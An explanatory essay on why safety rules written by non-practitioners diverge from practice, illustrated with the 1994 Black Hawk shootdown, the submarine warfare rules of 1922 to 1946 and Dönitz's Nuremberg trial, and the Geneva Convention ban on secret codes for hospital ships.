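# Why safety rules written without technical expertise differ from practice, and how drafting can narrow the gap

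## Why written safety rules and actual practice come apart

The people who write safety rules for a technical field often do not work in it. Legislators, diplomats and officials have decided what a submarine captain must do before sinking a merchant ship, which software a security researcher may send abroad, and how the developer of an AI model must assess it for danger. Few of them had experience of the work they were regulating. Many of their rules work well enough, but others require things that people do not do, or could not do if they tried. Such rules from both the 1920s and the 2020s have drawn much the same complaint, that the people who wrote them did not understand the work.

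A drafting gap is a difference between what a rule's text requires and what the people bound by it do or can do, caused by how its drafters wrote it. A drafter is anyone who decides the wording, including appointed experts and members of parliament. A practitioner is someone who does the work the rule governs. The cause is the most important part of the definition of a drafting gap, because practice also departs from text for several reasons unrelated to drafting, and a critic who sees people ignoring a rule can easily blame the wrong one.

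### Telling a drafting gap from its rivals

The simplest alternative explanation for the gap is that practitioners understand a rule and could follow it but choose not to. The chapter *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* uses the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 to distinguish such violations from errors. The experiment's planners made mistakes, and an operator's slip took the reactor below the required power. In the last half hour, however, the operators deliberately violated the plant's safety procedures to create conditions for repeating the test of an electrical device, and the account does not attribute their decision to the wording of the procedures.

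When enforcement is weak, people could comply but have little reason to, as when a fishing boat lands more than its quota on a coast without inspectors. In his 1983 article *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, the law professor Colin Diver counts overfishing among the offences that are easy to conceal, and would therefore expect the rules against them to be especially plain.

Political compromise is harder to recognise, because the drafters may know that the wording is poor. According to Diver, each added detail is harder to negotiate when more people have to agree on a text and their values are further apart, so legislatures and multi-member commissions tend to settle for loose wording. Vagueness can also serve someone's interests. For some thirty years the US Federal Communications Commission licensed television stations under criteria that critics considered a prime example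 of obscurity. Diver finds it plausible that existing broadcasters kept the criteria obscure, since a costly and unpredictable contest discouraged challengers. That would be regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it in its own interest, and engineering advice would not have fixed it.

The remaining alternative explanation is that technology changed after the rule took effect. *Rules and Reversibility*, a law review article, gives the example of a speed limit of sixty miles an hour that suits present cars and roads, set when lawmakers can already foresee engineering that will make eighty safe. The drafting is at fault if the drafters could foresee the change and still fixed the number with no easy way to amend it. If nobody could have foreseen the change, the rule was sound when written and became outdated later.

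Three questions help show whether a rule differs from practice because its drafters lacked expertise: whether a practitioner reading the draft could have predicted the problem, whether one did say so, and why the objection did not change the text. If no practitioner could have predicted the problem, more expertise would not have helped. If practitioners could have predicted it but nobody asked them, lack of expertise is the most likely explanation. It is still a good explanation if practitioners objected and the drafters did not understand the objection. But if the drafters understood the objection and overrode it, to keep a coalition together or to please an industry, the explanation must be political.

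Failures look predictable once they have happened. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel (2017) complains that accident investigators often invent stories about the past, usually of the form "if only they had done X". An objection recorded before a rule is adopted is therefore much better evidence than criticism made after it fails. Practitioners also have their own interests. When the US Federal Aviation Administration barred airline pilots from flying past their sixtieth birthday, the pilots' association criticised the rule intensely, while the flying public kept silent. Diver points out that this silence proved little about what passengers stood to gain, since pilots are few and already organised, unlike passengers. The association dropped its opposition in 1980, citing its success in adjusting salaries and pensions to the retirement age. An objection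 is the strongest evidence when it identifies a specific way the rule will fail and later practice confirms it.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, the task as the rule-writer pictures it, from work as done, the task as people carry it out. Hollnagel traces the distinction to French ergonomics of the 1950s. In his explanation of the gap, anyone who prescribes how to do a job must first assume the conditions in which people will do it, so work as imagined depends on a world as imagined. Those assumptions can be nearly accurate in a chip factory or a pharmaceutical plant, where small discrepancies cost so much that the owners pay to control the conditions. Hollnagel thinks such control is unachievable in most other industries, including aviation, and perhaps not even desirable.

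Everyone who plans work has to imagine it, even when the work is their own. A nurse who plans her morning and then finds two extra patients on the ward changes the plan right away, because she is also the one doing the work. People who write procedures for others can't make this correction, because they usually write somewhere else, at an earlier time, and without current knowledge of the daily job. In Hollnagel's account, they do their best, but they have too little time, and their information is late, incomplete and partly out of date. A legislator is further from the work than a hospital manager, who can at least walk down to the ward and reissue the procedure next month, and a treaty delegation is further still.

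Hollnagel rejects the assumption that practice is right and the rule wrong as firmly as he rejects the reverse, an older habit he finds in the time-and-motion studies of early industrial management. Working conditions keep changing, so a rule rewritten to copy today's practice would soon be wrong again. He would rather study what shapes the work, keep its variation within acceptable limits, and treat each mismatch between rule and practice as information.

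Little of this has been tested, according to Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*. They count Hollnagel among a handful of "giants" whose metaphors industry adopted before anybody checked their predictions, and they make the same charge against most of the field's other leading ideas. Their first remedies are to study ordinary work and to describe it before prescribing changes to it, which is close to what Hollnagel recommends. The vocabulary is safe to use as a description, but only the facts of a case can show that a particular rule failed because its author was far from the work.

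Research on workplace rules shows the same disagreement about who knows best. Hale and Borys's 2013 review of the literature since 1986, *Working to rule, or working safely?*, found two opposed views. In the top-down view, rules are fixed, comprehensive limits that management imposes on workers, and a violation is bad behaviour to suppress. In the bottom-up view, rules are local and changeable, operators are the experts who construct them, and competence is largely the ability to adapt a rule to the case at hand.

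Top-down rules are written down, so an inspector can check them, a newcomer can learn from them, and everyone knows the consequences of breaking them. But managers come to see rule-making as a job they finish once. When an exception turns up, they add another rule, and when the work doesn't match the rules, they try to change the work. Bottom-up rules cope with exceptions and draw on experience. But they may not be written down, which leaves regulators and novices unaware of them, and an outsider cannot easily tell a skilled adaptation from a careless shortcut.

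Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, interviewed twelve of the 55 members of a Dutch air force squadron and collected 33 situations in which one of the unit's goals, usually compliance with the rules, interfered with another. For example, requesting land for an exercise took at least two weeks of paperwork until somebody reduced the necessary information to a single page. In 22 of the 33 situations, the squadron had developed its own routine. Ten of these routines stayed within the rules, and twelve broke a rule or guideline, though sometimes this was only a learning goal that the person had set for himself. People outside the unit could not see seven of those twelve. Safety improved in four of the 22 cases and became slightly worse in four.

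The researchers had picked the squadron because it seemed good at such improvisation, and they scored the risks themselves from interviews, so the proportions are weak evidence about other workplaces. More relevant to drafting, only one of the 22 routines had been tested for new risks, and none had been added to the official rules. The people who wrote the rules had no way to learn about the problems the squadron had found in them.

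Hale and Borys propose to put monitoring and adapting rules at the centre of managing them, rather than choosing between the two views. That is feasible inside one company, but a statute or treaty is top-down by nature, because courts and foreign governments need one text that they can all read, and amending it may take years. Practitioners will have to live for a long time with the effects of anything the drafters fail to learn before adoption, which makes the form of the rule an important choice.

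### Bright lines and open-ended duties

A drafter can write a bright-line rule, which sets a fixed test such as a number, or an open-ended duty, such as "reasonable care", which leaves whoever applies it to decide what it requires. (Lawyers often call such a duty a "standard", which in engineering means a detailed specification.) Diver illustrates the choice with the retirement of airline pilots. Suppose a policymaker wants pilots to stop flying when the risk they pose outweighs the cost of replacing them. One wording grounds every pilot at sixty, another grounds any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", and a third uses tables that combine age, experience, hours flown, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors.

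Diver judges the wordings on three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have a settled meaning among the people it addresses, accessible if they can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the behaviour that the policymaker wanted. The age limit is transparent, but it grounds many healthy pilots and may let some dangerous ones keep flying. The "unreasonable risk" wording seems congruent, but it may not produce the intended behaviour if examiners disagree about what it means. The tables may sort the pilots well, but they take a great deal of work.

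Adding exemptions does not remove the trade-off between making a rule clear and making it measure the right thing. An exemption for robust sixty-year-olds, for example, has to define "robust." Defining it as "reasonably healthy" makes the rule vague again, while a test of lifting 150 pounds and running five miles in forty minutes is clear but measures the wrong thing. Diver argues that as a rule becomes more precise, mistakes in writing it may replace mistakes in applying it.

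Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules typically cost more to create, while open-ended standards tend to cost more each time someone has to interpret them, whether before acting or in court afterwards. If a precise rule costs a hundred units more to write and saves one unit at each use, it recovers the extra cost after a hundred uses. Precision therefore suits a question that many people face often, such as how fast to drive, but is a poor fit for one that is rare and varied. Kaplow adds that people can only follow a law if they can find out what it requires, so a duty whose details a judge fills in later guides them less well when they are deciding what to do.

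In a later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) separates two choices that debates about vagueness tend to conflate: how finely the law distinguishes between cases, and whether somebody supplies the detail at adoption or after the event. A bright-line rule can be crude, like the age limit, or very fine, like the tables. A drafter who worries that a number will catch the wrong people can therefore write a finer rule instead of retreating to "reasonable care", if he knows enough to write one.

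Writing a good bright-line rule takes expertise. The drafter must know how closely the measured quantity follows the danger across all the cases the rule will cover, who will end up on the wrong side of the line, and how fast the relationship between the quantity and the danger is likely to shift. An open-ended duty also requires knowledge, but at a later date and from other people. The phrase "reasonable care" works in medicine because doctors broadly share an idea of competent treatment and can testify to it. In a field without such common practice, practitioners have to guess what the phrase requires, and a judge has nobody to ask. The drafter of an open-ended duty must therefore know whether the field has an agreed method yet, and whether the people who will apply the duty can recognise it.

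Official advice has tended to favour precision. In the 1970s the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, urged it on regulators of securities, immigration, parole and banking. Diver, who drew on a report he had prepared for the Conference, thought the right degree of precision varied from rule to rule, but he still favoured the age-sixty limit. A clear rule may be the best one available even if it is sometimes unfair.

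### Six faults to look for

When drafters get a rule wrong because they lack technical knowledge, they tend to make one of a few kinds of mistake. These kinds overlap, and a bad rule may contain several.

- A duty nobody can meet: a landlord must guarantee that no tenant will ever slip on the stairs.
- A model borrowed from an older technology: every car, electric ones included, must pass a yearly test of its exhaust.
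- A poor proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in badly for what the drafter cares about: a school grades reading ability by the number of books a pupil borrows.
- A definition that is too broad: a ban on knives in school takes in the cutlery in the canteen.
- A duty with no agreed method: a nursery must certify that each toy is "good for the imagination".
- Technical detail that ages: an office must accept complaints by fax.

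A practitioner would notice most of these faults on a first reading. A duty with no agreed method is the most likely to be missed, because it sounds like common sense and the difficulty appears only when someone tries to comply. Details that will go out of date are still current when the rule is adopted, so a practitioner can at best say which numbers are likely to change. An overbroad definition may be deliberate if the drafters worry more about loopholes than about covering harmless cases, so the type of fault alone does not show what caused it.

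### Expert drafters and the shootdown of 1994

If drafters' ignorance of the work fully explained the gap between rules and practice, rules written by experienced professionals would stay close to practice. The shooting down of two American helicopters in 1994 is a test of this because the people who drafted the rules knew the field.

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters and helicopters belonged to the same operation, which had protected the Kurdish population since 1991 and enforced a no-fly zone. An American radar aircraft was controlling the airspace. Military professionals who knew this kind of flying well had written the procedures.

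Those procedures were written to keep friendly aircraft apart or make them recognisable to each other. Fighters were to sweep the zone with radar before any other aircraft entered, and aircraft entering it were to switch to a particular identification code and radio frequency. But practice had drifted from these rules. Army helicopters often went in before the sweep, and their crews kept the code and frequency they used outside the zone. When the fighter pilots queried the Black Hawks electronically that morning, they got no reliable friendly reply. They flew past to look, mistook the helicopters for Soviet-made Iraqi ones, and fired on them.

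Scott Snook, an army officer who studied the accident for his book *Friendly Fire* (2000), calls the slow separation of local practice from written procedure "practical drift". In his account, roughly, planners write tight rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends closely on every other. On ordinary days the units hardly depend on each other, so the rules seem like a burden and each unit adjusts them to suit its own task. The adjustments work, newcomers learn them as the normal way to do the job, and months go by without an accident. When the units eventually do depend on each other, each has departed from the written procedure in its own way but still assumes that the others are following it.

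The gap between the procedures and practice grew after adoption, through small changes that made sense to the people who made them. Judged by the three questions, it was mostly not a drafting gap. Crews were able to change a code or a frequency, and an officer reading the procedures in 1991 would have had little reason to call them unworkable. At most, he might have guessed that people would tire of them. Defiance doesn't explain the gap any better, since the crews were following what had become the normal way of working around the procedures.

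A difference between text and practice is therefore poor evidence by itself that the drafters lacked expertise, because it can grow just as wide when they had plenty. More knowledgeable drafters would not have prevented this accident, though regular checks on how the units were actually flying might have. The Dutch squadron, with its seven hidden breaches and one tested routine, was in much the same position on a small scale but had better luck.

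## Submarine warfare rules, 1922 to 1946

During the First World War, German submarines torpedoed merchant ships without warning and came close to cutting off Britain's overseas trade. The naval powers spent much of the next two decades trying to abolish the submarine or, failing that, to control how captains used it. They never abolished it, but they agreed on a rule for attacks on merchant ships, which dozens of states eventually accepted. Germany and the United States both set the rule aside in the Second World War. The conference records suggest that this was not simply a case of diplomats knowing nothing about submarines.

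### What Article 22 required

The rule is Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty, which Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed on 22 April 1930. Hansard (1935), the official report of British parliamentary debates, has the full text because Sir Bolton Eyres Monsell, the minister in charge of the navy, read it to the Commons in June 1935.

Submarines must follow the same international law as surface vessels when dealing with merchant ships. Neither a submarine nor a surface warship may sink or disable a merchant ship without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety. Lifeboats count as a place of safety only if the people in them will be safe in the sea and weather conditions at the time, because land is close or another vessel can take them aboard. The only exceptions are ships that persistently refuse to stop after a proper summons or actively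 resist visit or search.

France and Italy did not ratify the treaty, so Monsell considered only Britain, the United States and Japan legally bound. Germany had just promised to follow the rule whatever other powers did. Article 22, unlike most of the treaty, had no expiry date, but its supporters wanted more states to join. In March 1936, Hull's telegram *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Atherton)* (1936) authorised the American embassy in London to sign a separate document for that purpose. This document became the London Protocol of 6 November 1936, which repeats Article 22 word for word. The legal database lagen.nu lists 53 parties in its entry *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936).

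### What obedience demanded of a submarine

The law for surface vessels assumed a ship like a cruiser, which could overtake a merchant ship, send a party to inspect its papers and cargo, and then either put a crew aboard to sail it to port or take everyone off before sinking it. The rules for submarines borrowed this procedure from an older technology. An American writer went through the procedure as a submarine would have to carry it out in an article that the U.S. Naval Institute published in 1932, seven years before the Second World War.

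The trouble began with the approach, because a submarine had to fire its short-range torpedoes from a favourable position ahead of a moving target. It could hardly ever reach that position on the surface, since a merchant ship that saw it on the horizon would probably get away. It therefore had to close in underwater and come up near the bow of the oncoming ship.

A submarine that surfaced gave up its concealment when it was closest to danger. The merchant ship might ram it, fire on it if armed, or give away its position. The submarine had a few minutes to make a signal the merchant crew would recognise, while keeping the ship where a torpedo could still hit it. The writer thought many ships would try to escape, because the average submarine lacked both the speed and the guns to make escape look very risky.

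If the ship did stop, the submarine had to stay on the surface while its men searched the vessel. It presumably had no crew to spare for sailing a captured ship to port, so the remaining option was to sink it. But on the open sea, the submarine had nowhere it could lawfully put the passengers and crew. "A submarine isn't even a safe place for its own personnel", the writer observed. A captain who followed the rules would therefore have to let the ship go after revealing his position to the enemy. The writer called the whole proceeding futile.

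This describes a submarine alone on the open sea. A captain could meet the conditions close to shore in calm weather, or with another vessel standing by. A later paper on submarine law from the Naval Submarine League, an American association, describes German submarines doing roughly this at the start of the First World War, when they took passengers and crews off the ships they intercepted. A captain could always comply by not attacking, so obedience was possible, but it usually meant giving up attacks on trade.

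The 1932 writer objected mainly that Article 22 allowed too much. Under the older law, a warship could use force to stop a merchant ship that fled, but flight alone did not justify sinking it with people on board. He thought the exception for "persistent refusal to stop" permitted such a sinking, whether the ship was a small cargo boat or a 50,000-ton liner. He wanted to delete the detailed paragraph and keep only the general statement that submarines must follow the rules for surface ships.

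### What the drafters knew

The wording comes from Elihu Root, an American delegate to the Washington Conference of 1921–22 who was an international lawyer and former secretary of state. An article from the mid-1920s, also published by the U.S. Naval Institute, quotes conference minutes showing that Root's delegation had naval advice. The president had appointed an advisory committee of 21 people, and Rear Admiral W. L. Rodgers headed the subcommittee on submarines.

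The advisers opposed abolishing submarines, which they valued as scouts and as weapons against warships. They recommended that submarines follow the same rules as surface vessels when visiting and searching merchant ships, a principle that critics would later call impractical. They saw no reason to expect submarine captains to disobey more often than other captains. The full committee adopted the report unanimously, and the American delegation's naval advisers also opposed abolition.

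Root was more realistic about what the principle would mean. In one resolution, he restated the existing law, under which a submarine that could not capture a ship lawfully had to let it go. In another, he acknowledged the "practical impossibility" of using submarines to destroy commerce without breaking that law, and proposed to ban such use altogether. He reminded the delegates of Germany's wartime excuse that its submarines could not follow the surface rules. "Germany declared it to be impossible, and it was impossible," the minutes record. He saw this as a reason to end submarine attacks on merchant ships rather than relax the rule. The Spectator (1922) reported his intention within days.

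Britain had failed to get the submarine abolished at the Washington conference. Its delegate, Arthur Balfour, told the conference that Root's document gave the British a second line of defence now that they had lost the first. He then proposed that the five powers accept the ban among themselves at once. Root had meant the ban only as an invitation to other states, to take effect after they had agreed, but he accepted the change without consulting his American colleagues. According to the Naval Institute article, this gave Britain half of the abolition it had been refused.

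Other delegates noticed weaknesses in the text. Carlo Schanzer of Italy wanted a definition of a merchant ship, partly to settle whether a regularly armed one qualified. Root answered that no term in the history of international law had been better understood. Lord Lee of Britain said technical experts were unsure what "commerce destroyer" covered. Root thought it covered the whole process of attack and seizure but did not want to go into details, and his colleague Henry Cabot Lodge warned against "making catalogues". Sir John Salmond, a jurist in the British Empire delegation, asked whether a ship that ignored a warning would still be immune from attack until everyone aboard was safe. Lodge replied that the delegates were there to settle a policy.

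The resulting treaty also made anyone who broke the rules on merchant ships liable to trial as if for piracy. France signed but never ratified it, so it never came into force.

By the London conference of 1930, the United States had come to support abolishing submarines, partly because Japan had replaced Britain as its most likely enemy. Italy would accept abolition if everyone did, while France and Japan refused. Lawrence Douglas, writing for the Naval Submarine League, attributes these positions mostly to each country's strategic needs. Britain depended on sea trade, and France saw submarines as a way to offset larger fleets.

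Lawyers then wrote the rule. *LIMITING SIZE OF SUBMARINES*, a wireless report of 8 April 1930 in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, describes a Committee of Experts that dealt with how large submarines could be and a separate Jurists' Committee that dealt with how navies could use them. The conference committee adopted the jurists' report unanimously. The jurists' text dropped the 1922 treaty's outright ban on commerce destruction and its piracy clause, but kept the old procedure for surface ships, with its exceptions written out.

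Britain clearly influenced the 1922 text, but its influence on the 1930 text is harder to establish. The 1932 critic suspected a hidden purpose because the powers had drafted Article 22 only after the British and American proposals for abolition had failed. But according to a news report from the conference, reprinted in theleansubmariner's *the last chance to eliminate the rattlesnakes of the seas is over* (2022), the French delegate Leygues proposed the committee that would apply the rules for surface ships to submarines. France wanted to keep its submarines, and a promise to use them decently may have made that easier to defend, in which case the rule suited both sides of the argument over abolition.

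On the central point, ignorance is a poor explanation. The man who wrote the first version had said openly that submarines could not make war on trade while obeying the rule, and the official American record of the conference had been in print since 1922. The jurists of 1930 may not have asked a submarine officer to explain the procedure, but the problem was already on record. The governments made a political choice to keep a rule that, if obeyed, would stop most submarine attacks on merchant ships.

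### From the first orders to unrestricted warfare

When Monsell told the Commons in 1935 that Germany had agreed never to resort to unrestricted submarine warfare again, the Labour member Aneurin Bevan asked whether a nation on the verge of defeat would keep the agreement if breaking it could bring victory. Monsell called this a policy of despair that would rule out treaties with anyone. The rule failed sooner than Bevan had suggested, as Germany abandoned it while winning and the United States abandoned it on its first day of war.

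Germany at first ordered its submarines to comply. Hitler decreed that none should attack a merchant ship without first challenging it and making sure the people aboard were safe. But on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia* without warning. According to the Naval Submarine League paper, the submarine's commander was afraid to report the sinking, so the German government denied responsibility in good faith. Hitler then forbade attacks on passenger steamers, even those escorted by warships.

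Submarines achieved little under these restrictions, and British measures made them more dangerous to follow. Britain armed its merchant ships, sent many of them in convoy and ordered them to report the position of any submarine they sighted. On 1 October 1939 the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, announced that it had told merchant ships to ram submarines if possible. A submarine captain who surfaced to order a ship to stop now faced most of the dangers that the 1932 article had listed.

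Germany loosened its orders to submarines in stages, according to the judgment of the International Military Tribunal, the Allied court that tried German leaders at Nuremberg after the war. On 21 September 1939 it allowed attacks on any ship, including neutral ships, sailing without lights at night in the English Channel. On 17 October it ordered attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships, on the ground that they would resist. In January 1940 it extended attacks without warning to one area after another, and by 18 January submarines could sink ships this way in any waters near enemy coasts where Germany could plausibly blame the sinkings on mines.

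That last order spared American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships. German captains could evidently still tell ships apart when their government wanted to avoid a quarrel, even if they could not rescue crews. The danger of surfacing explains part of the change in orders, but it does not explain the pretense that mines had sunk neutral ships, which was meant to hide what Germany was doing.

The United States moved much faster. Within about six hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. He gave the order before any American captain had tried and failed to stop and search a Japanese merchant ship. American submarine crews had trained between the wars to scout for the fleet and attack warships, although their officers expected such an order within a week of any war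 starting.

In a February 1946 statement, quoted in the Papers Past newspaper report *UNRESTRICTED WARFARE*, the US Navy accepted that the 1930 treaty had bound it. Its instructions had ruled out attacks on anything that was not unmistakably a warship. It said it had broken the treaty because obeying it would have meant a longer war and more casualties, and it expected criticism from theorists in "ivory towers". At the same time, Vice-Admiral Charles Lockwood, the wartime submarine commander, cited Japanese figures that American submarines had sunk 1,944 vessels, including 1,750 merchant ships.

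American commanders defied the rule. They understood what it required and could have obeyed it by leaving merchant ships alone, but they thought that would mean giving up too much.

Technological change explains less of the gap between the rules and practice. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers that technical progress had overtaken the law of naval warfare and that the 1936 treaty "proved insufficient". Aircraft did make it more dangerous for submarines to stay on the surface. But the 1932 article found the procedure unworkable even without considering aircraft, and Root had conceded the point in 1922.

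### Dönitz at Nuremberg

Karl Dönitz commanded Germany's submarines from the start of the war, and later its whole navy. The prosecutors at Nuremberg charged him, among other things, with waging submarine warfare contrary to the 1936 Protocol. In one order, he told captains not to pick up survivors and to care only for their own boat.

The Nuremberg judges declined to hold Dönitz guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships "in the actual circumstances of this case", after describing how Britain had armed the ships and made them part of its naval intelligence network. Schanzer had wanted the Washington delegates to define this category, but Root brushed the issue aside. The omission was a drafting defect, because with a definition in the treaty both navies would at least have known which rules applied to these ships.

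The Nuremberg judges found that Germany had violated the rules by sinking neutral ships inside zones it had declared closed. Both Germany and Britain had used such zones in the First World War, and the powers that agreed on the texts of 1922, 1930 and 1936 knew this but made no exception for them.

The defence argued that a submarine's own safety came before rescue and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The International Military Tribunal answered, "This may be so, but the Protocol is explicit." It held that a commander who could not rescue the people on a merchant ship was not allowed to sink it, and should let it "pass harmless before his periscope". The judges found Dönitz guilty of violating the Protocol on this point too, though they were not satisfied that he had deliberately ordered the killing of survivors.

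Dönitz's lawyer, the German naval judge Otto Kranzbühler, meanwhile tried to show that the Allies had done the same. In March 1946 he asked to question Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American Pacific Fleet, and to see the Admiralty's files. According to *Sinking the “Fellowship of the Sea”*, an essay by the US Navy lawyer Harbin, the American judge, Francis Biddle, insisted that the court allow the questions to Nimitz. Kranzbühler submitted the written answers on 2 July. Nimitz confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. He also said that American submarines did not, as a general principle, rescue enemy survivors if doing so would put the submarine in undue additional danger or keep it from its next task.

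The judges also considered an Admiralty order, announced on 8 May 1940, to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. They did not base any part of Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of submarine law, citing "all of the facts proved" and in particular this order and Nimitz's answers. He received ten years in prison for his other offences.

Nimitz's evidence proved only that the American navy had not followed the law either, although Harbin concludes that it proved the law impractical. The judges accepted that rescue might have been impossible and still found a violation, so they cannot have thought that impossibility excused a captain who fired. Their lenient sentence fits better with a reluctance to punish a German admiral for conduct that the victors shared. Even so, captains have little reason to obey a rule if breaking it leads to a conviction but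 no punishment.

### The American Handbook and its seventh exception

The Protocol remains in force and still binds the United States. The US Navy broke the rule throughout the Pacific war and has since had to decide what to tell its officers about it. The naval lawyer Robertson writes that in both the 1955 manual and its 1987 successor, *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, the navy struggled with the gap between the treaty and what states did.

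The Handbook takes the Protocol as its basis, "coupled with" the customary practice of the countries that fought in and after the Second World War. It keeps the duty to put passengers and crew in safety before an attack, but lists seven situations in which the duty lapses. Persistent refusal to stop and active resistance come straight from the Protocol. Four more cover a merchant ship that sails in an enemy convoy, is armed, helps enemy intelligence, or serves as an auxiliary to the enemy's forces. (The 2017 edition, as Harbin quotes it, no longer counts weapons that a ship needs only against pirates or terrorists.)

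The seventh exception is much wider. It applies if the enemy has integrated its merchant shipping into its war effort and complying in the specific encounter would put the submarine in imminent danger or "otherwise preclude mission accomplishment". The Naval Submarine League paper calls this "an exception that swallows the rule" and compares it to telling soldiers to obey the laws of land warfare except when that would prevent them from completing the mission.

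The comparison is fair to the last few words of the exception. The exception has some limit because it requires looking at each encounter, so it would not justify declaring a whole ocean open to attack. But if a captain's mission is to sink merchant ships, any duty to spare one will preclude the mission's accomplishment, and a country in a major war will nearly always have drawn its shipping into the war effort. The paper's author accepts that such attacks would be lawful on the American reading, which he says most allies do not share. He still expects that commanders would withhold permission, because the attacks would do too much damage to the United States' legitimacy.

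### The case for keeping the rule

Harbin wants the law to reflect what submarines do, since rules that nobody can realistically follow weaken respect for the rest. A mid-1920s U.S. Naval Institute article had already rejected this reasoning. It criticized Root's new ban as vague and too broad but defended the old rule without reservation. If a submarine's size or build kept it from treating a merchant crew as the law required, the article argued, the law barred it to that extent from war on merchant shipping. Every weapon is unsuited to some tasks, so the article opposed rewriting the law to suit the submarine and argued for deterring violations instead.

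He was too optimistic in believing that every country except Germany had respected the rules in the First World War, since Britain had adopted closed zones of its own in retaliation. But the principle does not depend on that claim. The rule protects sailors and passengers, whose lives are worth no less because the attacker finds it hard to save them. Legal and naval specialists who knew the full record of the Second World War also upheld the rule. Their San Remo Manual of 1995, a non-binding restatement of the law of naval warfare, still holds submarines to the same duties as surface ships.

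The case is weaker on the form the drafters gave the rule in 1930. Root's version had stated explicitly that submarines could not lawfully be used as commerce destroyers, so a navy planning its fleet or a minister deciding whether to sign could see what he was giving up. Article 22 imposed nearly the same restriction through a procedure for stopping and searching ships, which a captain could begin but seldom finish. This made it easier for states that meant to keep their submarines to sign, but they might not discover how much they had promised until wartime.

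## Geneva Convention rules for hospital ships and medical aircraft

In August 1949, governments meeting in Geneva adopted four conventions on the victims of war. The First covers wounded and sick soldiers on land, and the Second covers the wounded, sick and shipwrecked at sea. Both protect the ships and aircraft that carry casualties, on conditions meant to keep an enemy from misusing them. Two of those conditions have worked badly in practice. Article 34 of the Second Convention says hospital ships may not "possess or use a secret code" for their communications. Article 36 of the First protects medical aircraft only while they fly at heights and times, and on routes, that the warring sides have agreed on.

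### The ban on secret codes

A hospital ship would make good cover for a spy because the enemy is not allowed to attack or capture it, it often sails near the fighting, and it needs a radio. In October 1914 the Royal Navy seized the German hospital ship *Ophelia*, whose crew had thrown papers overboard, and a British prize court ruled that Germany had used the ship for signalling.

The Second Convention treats a hospital ship's use of a secret code as an act harmful to the enemy. The ship can lose its protection as a result, but the enemy must first give a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to comply. According to the original commentary of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), quoted in *Secret Codes, Military Hospitals, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Principe, 2002), the ban guaranteed to belligerents that hospital ships would not misuse their transmitters,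 since there should be "nothing secret in their behaviour" towards the enemy.

People who knew naval warfare had worked on the text of the Second Geneva Convention for years. *The Updated ICRC Commentary on the Second Geneva Convention* (Demeyere, Henckaerts and colleagues, 2018) traces the text to a draft that a commission of experts adopted in Geneva in 1937. The Second World War prevented the conference planned for 1940, and government experts took up the work again in 1947. The following year, a sub-committee of the Admiralty examined their draft for the British government and welcomed the revision because two world wars had made the existing 1907 convention out of date (Inter-Departmental Committee on the Revision of the Geneva Conventions, *Report of the Admiralty Sub-Committee on the Proposed Maritime Convention*).

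The sub-committee knew that a ban on codes would cause trouble. During the war, the United States had let its hospital ships carry codes and ciphers to receive secret messages, because telling them openly about a sudden change of plan would have endangered the operation. The sub-committee saw some force in this argument but still supported the ban. It reasoned that nobody could guarantee that a crew with codes would use them only to receive messages.

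Regular broadcasts of a hospital ship's position would have helped to prevent accidental air attacks, but the sub-committee opposed making them compulsory because they could also reveal the location of a fleet. Hospital ships had accompanied the Allied landings in North Africa, for example, and such broadcasts would have given away the invasion force's approach.

Judged by the three questions used earlier to identify a drafting gap, the ban did not result from ignorance. Practitioners foresaw the problem and put it on record, and at least the British advisers understood the objection before deciding that abuse was the greater danger. They may have been right, because a code at the time was usually a book or a machine. An officer searching the ship could find it but could not tell how the crew had used it.

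The treaty's wording was less careful than the reasoning behind it. The English text prohibits secret codes for all communication, including receiving messages. Principe reports that the French and Spanish versions prohibit only sending encrypted messages, and the French has the same legal force as the English. On that reading, a hospital ship could do roughly what the American ships had done in the war. The treaty therefore leaves open the point the Admiralty had considered, and a naval officer reading the draft in only one language would have had no reason to notice.

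No similar ban applies on land. Principe, a lawyer in the US Air Force, argues that the drafters must have deliberately left it out of the First Convention, since they wrote both texts together. He concludes that a military hospital on land does not lose its protection merely by using an encrypted network. He still recommends letting observers from outside the US government verify that such networks carry only medical information.

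### Hospital ships in the Falklands War

The best-documented test of the ban came in 1982, when Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands. The British fleet was some 8,000 miles from home, so its wounded needed treatment at sea. Britain requisitioned the passenger ship *Uganda* and designated her a hospital ship. According to the official despatch in The Gazette, dockyard workers at Gibraltar fitted her out to treat and hold up to 300 casualties. Three naval survey ships, also hastily converted, carried the wounded.

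Sylvie Junod's 1985 account of the war, reprinted in the ICRC's *Argentina/United Kingdom, The Red Cross Box*, describes how the hospital ships communicated. Argentine ships could use radio stations on their own coast. The British had none nearby, so they relied on INMARSAT, a civilian satellite system, to link their hospital ships with each other and with bases in Britain. This was the first time medical transports had used satellite radio.

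The satellite link did not solve the problem of communicating with the fleet. A warship sending an uncoded message to a hospital ship might reveal its own position, and Article 34, which was meant to prevent spying, prohibited coded ones. Junod writes that the article in effect forbade a hospital ship to communicate with its own side's fleet. As a result, nobody could warn the ship that a group of wounded was coming, so its medical staff could not prepare for them.

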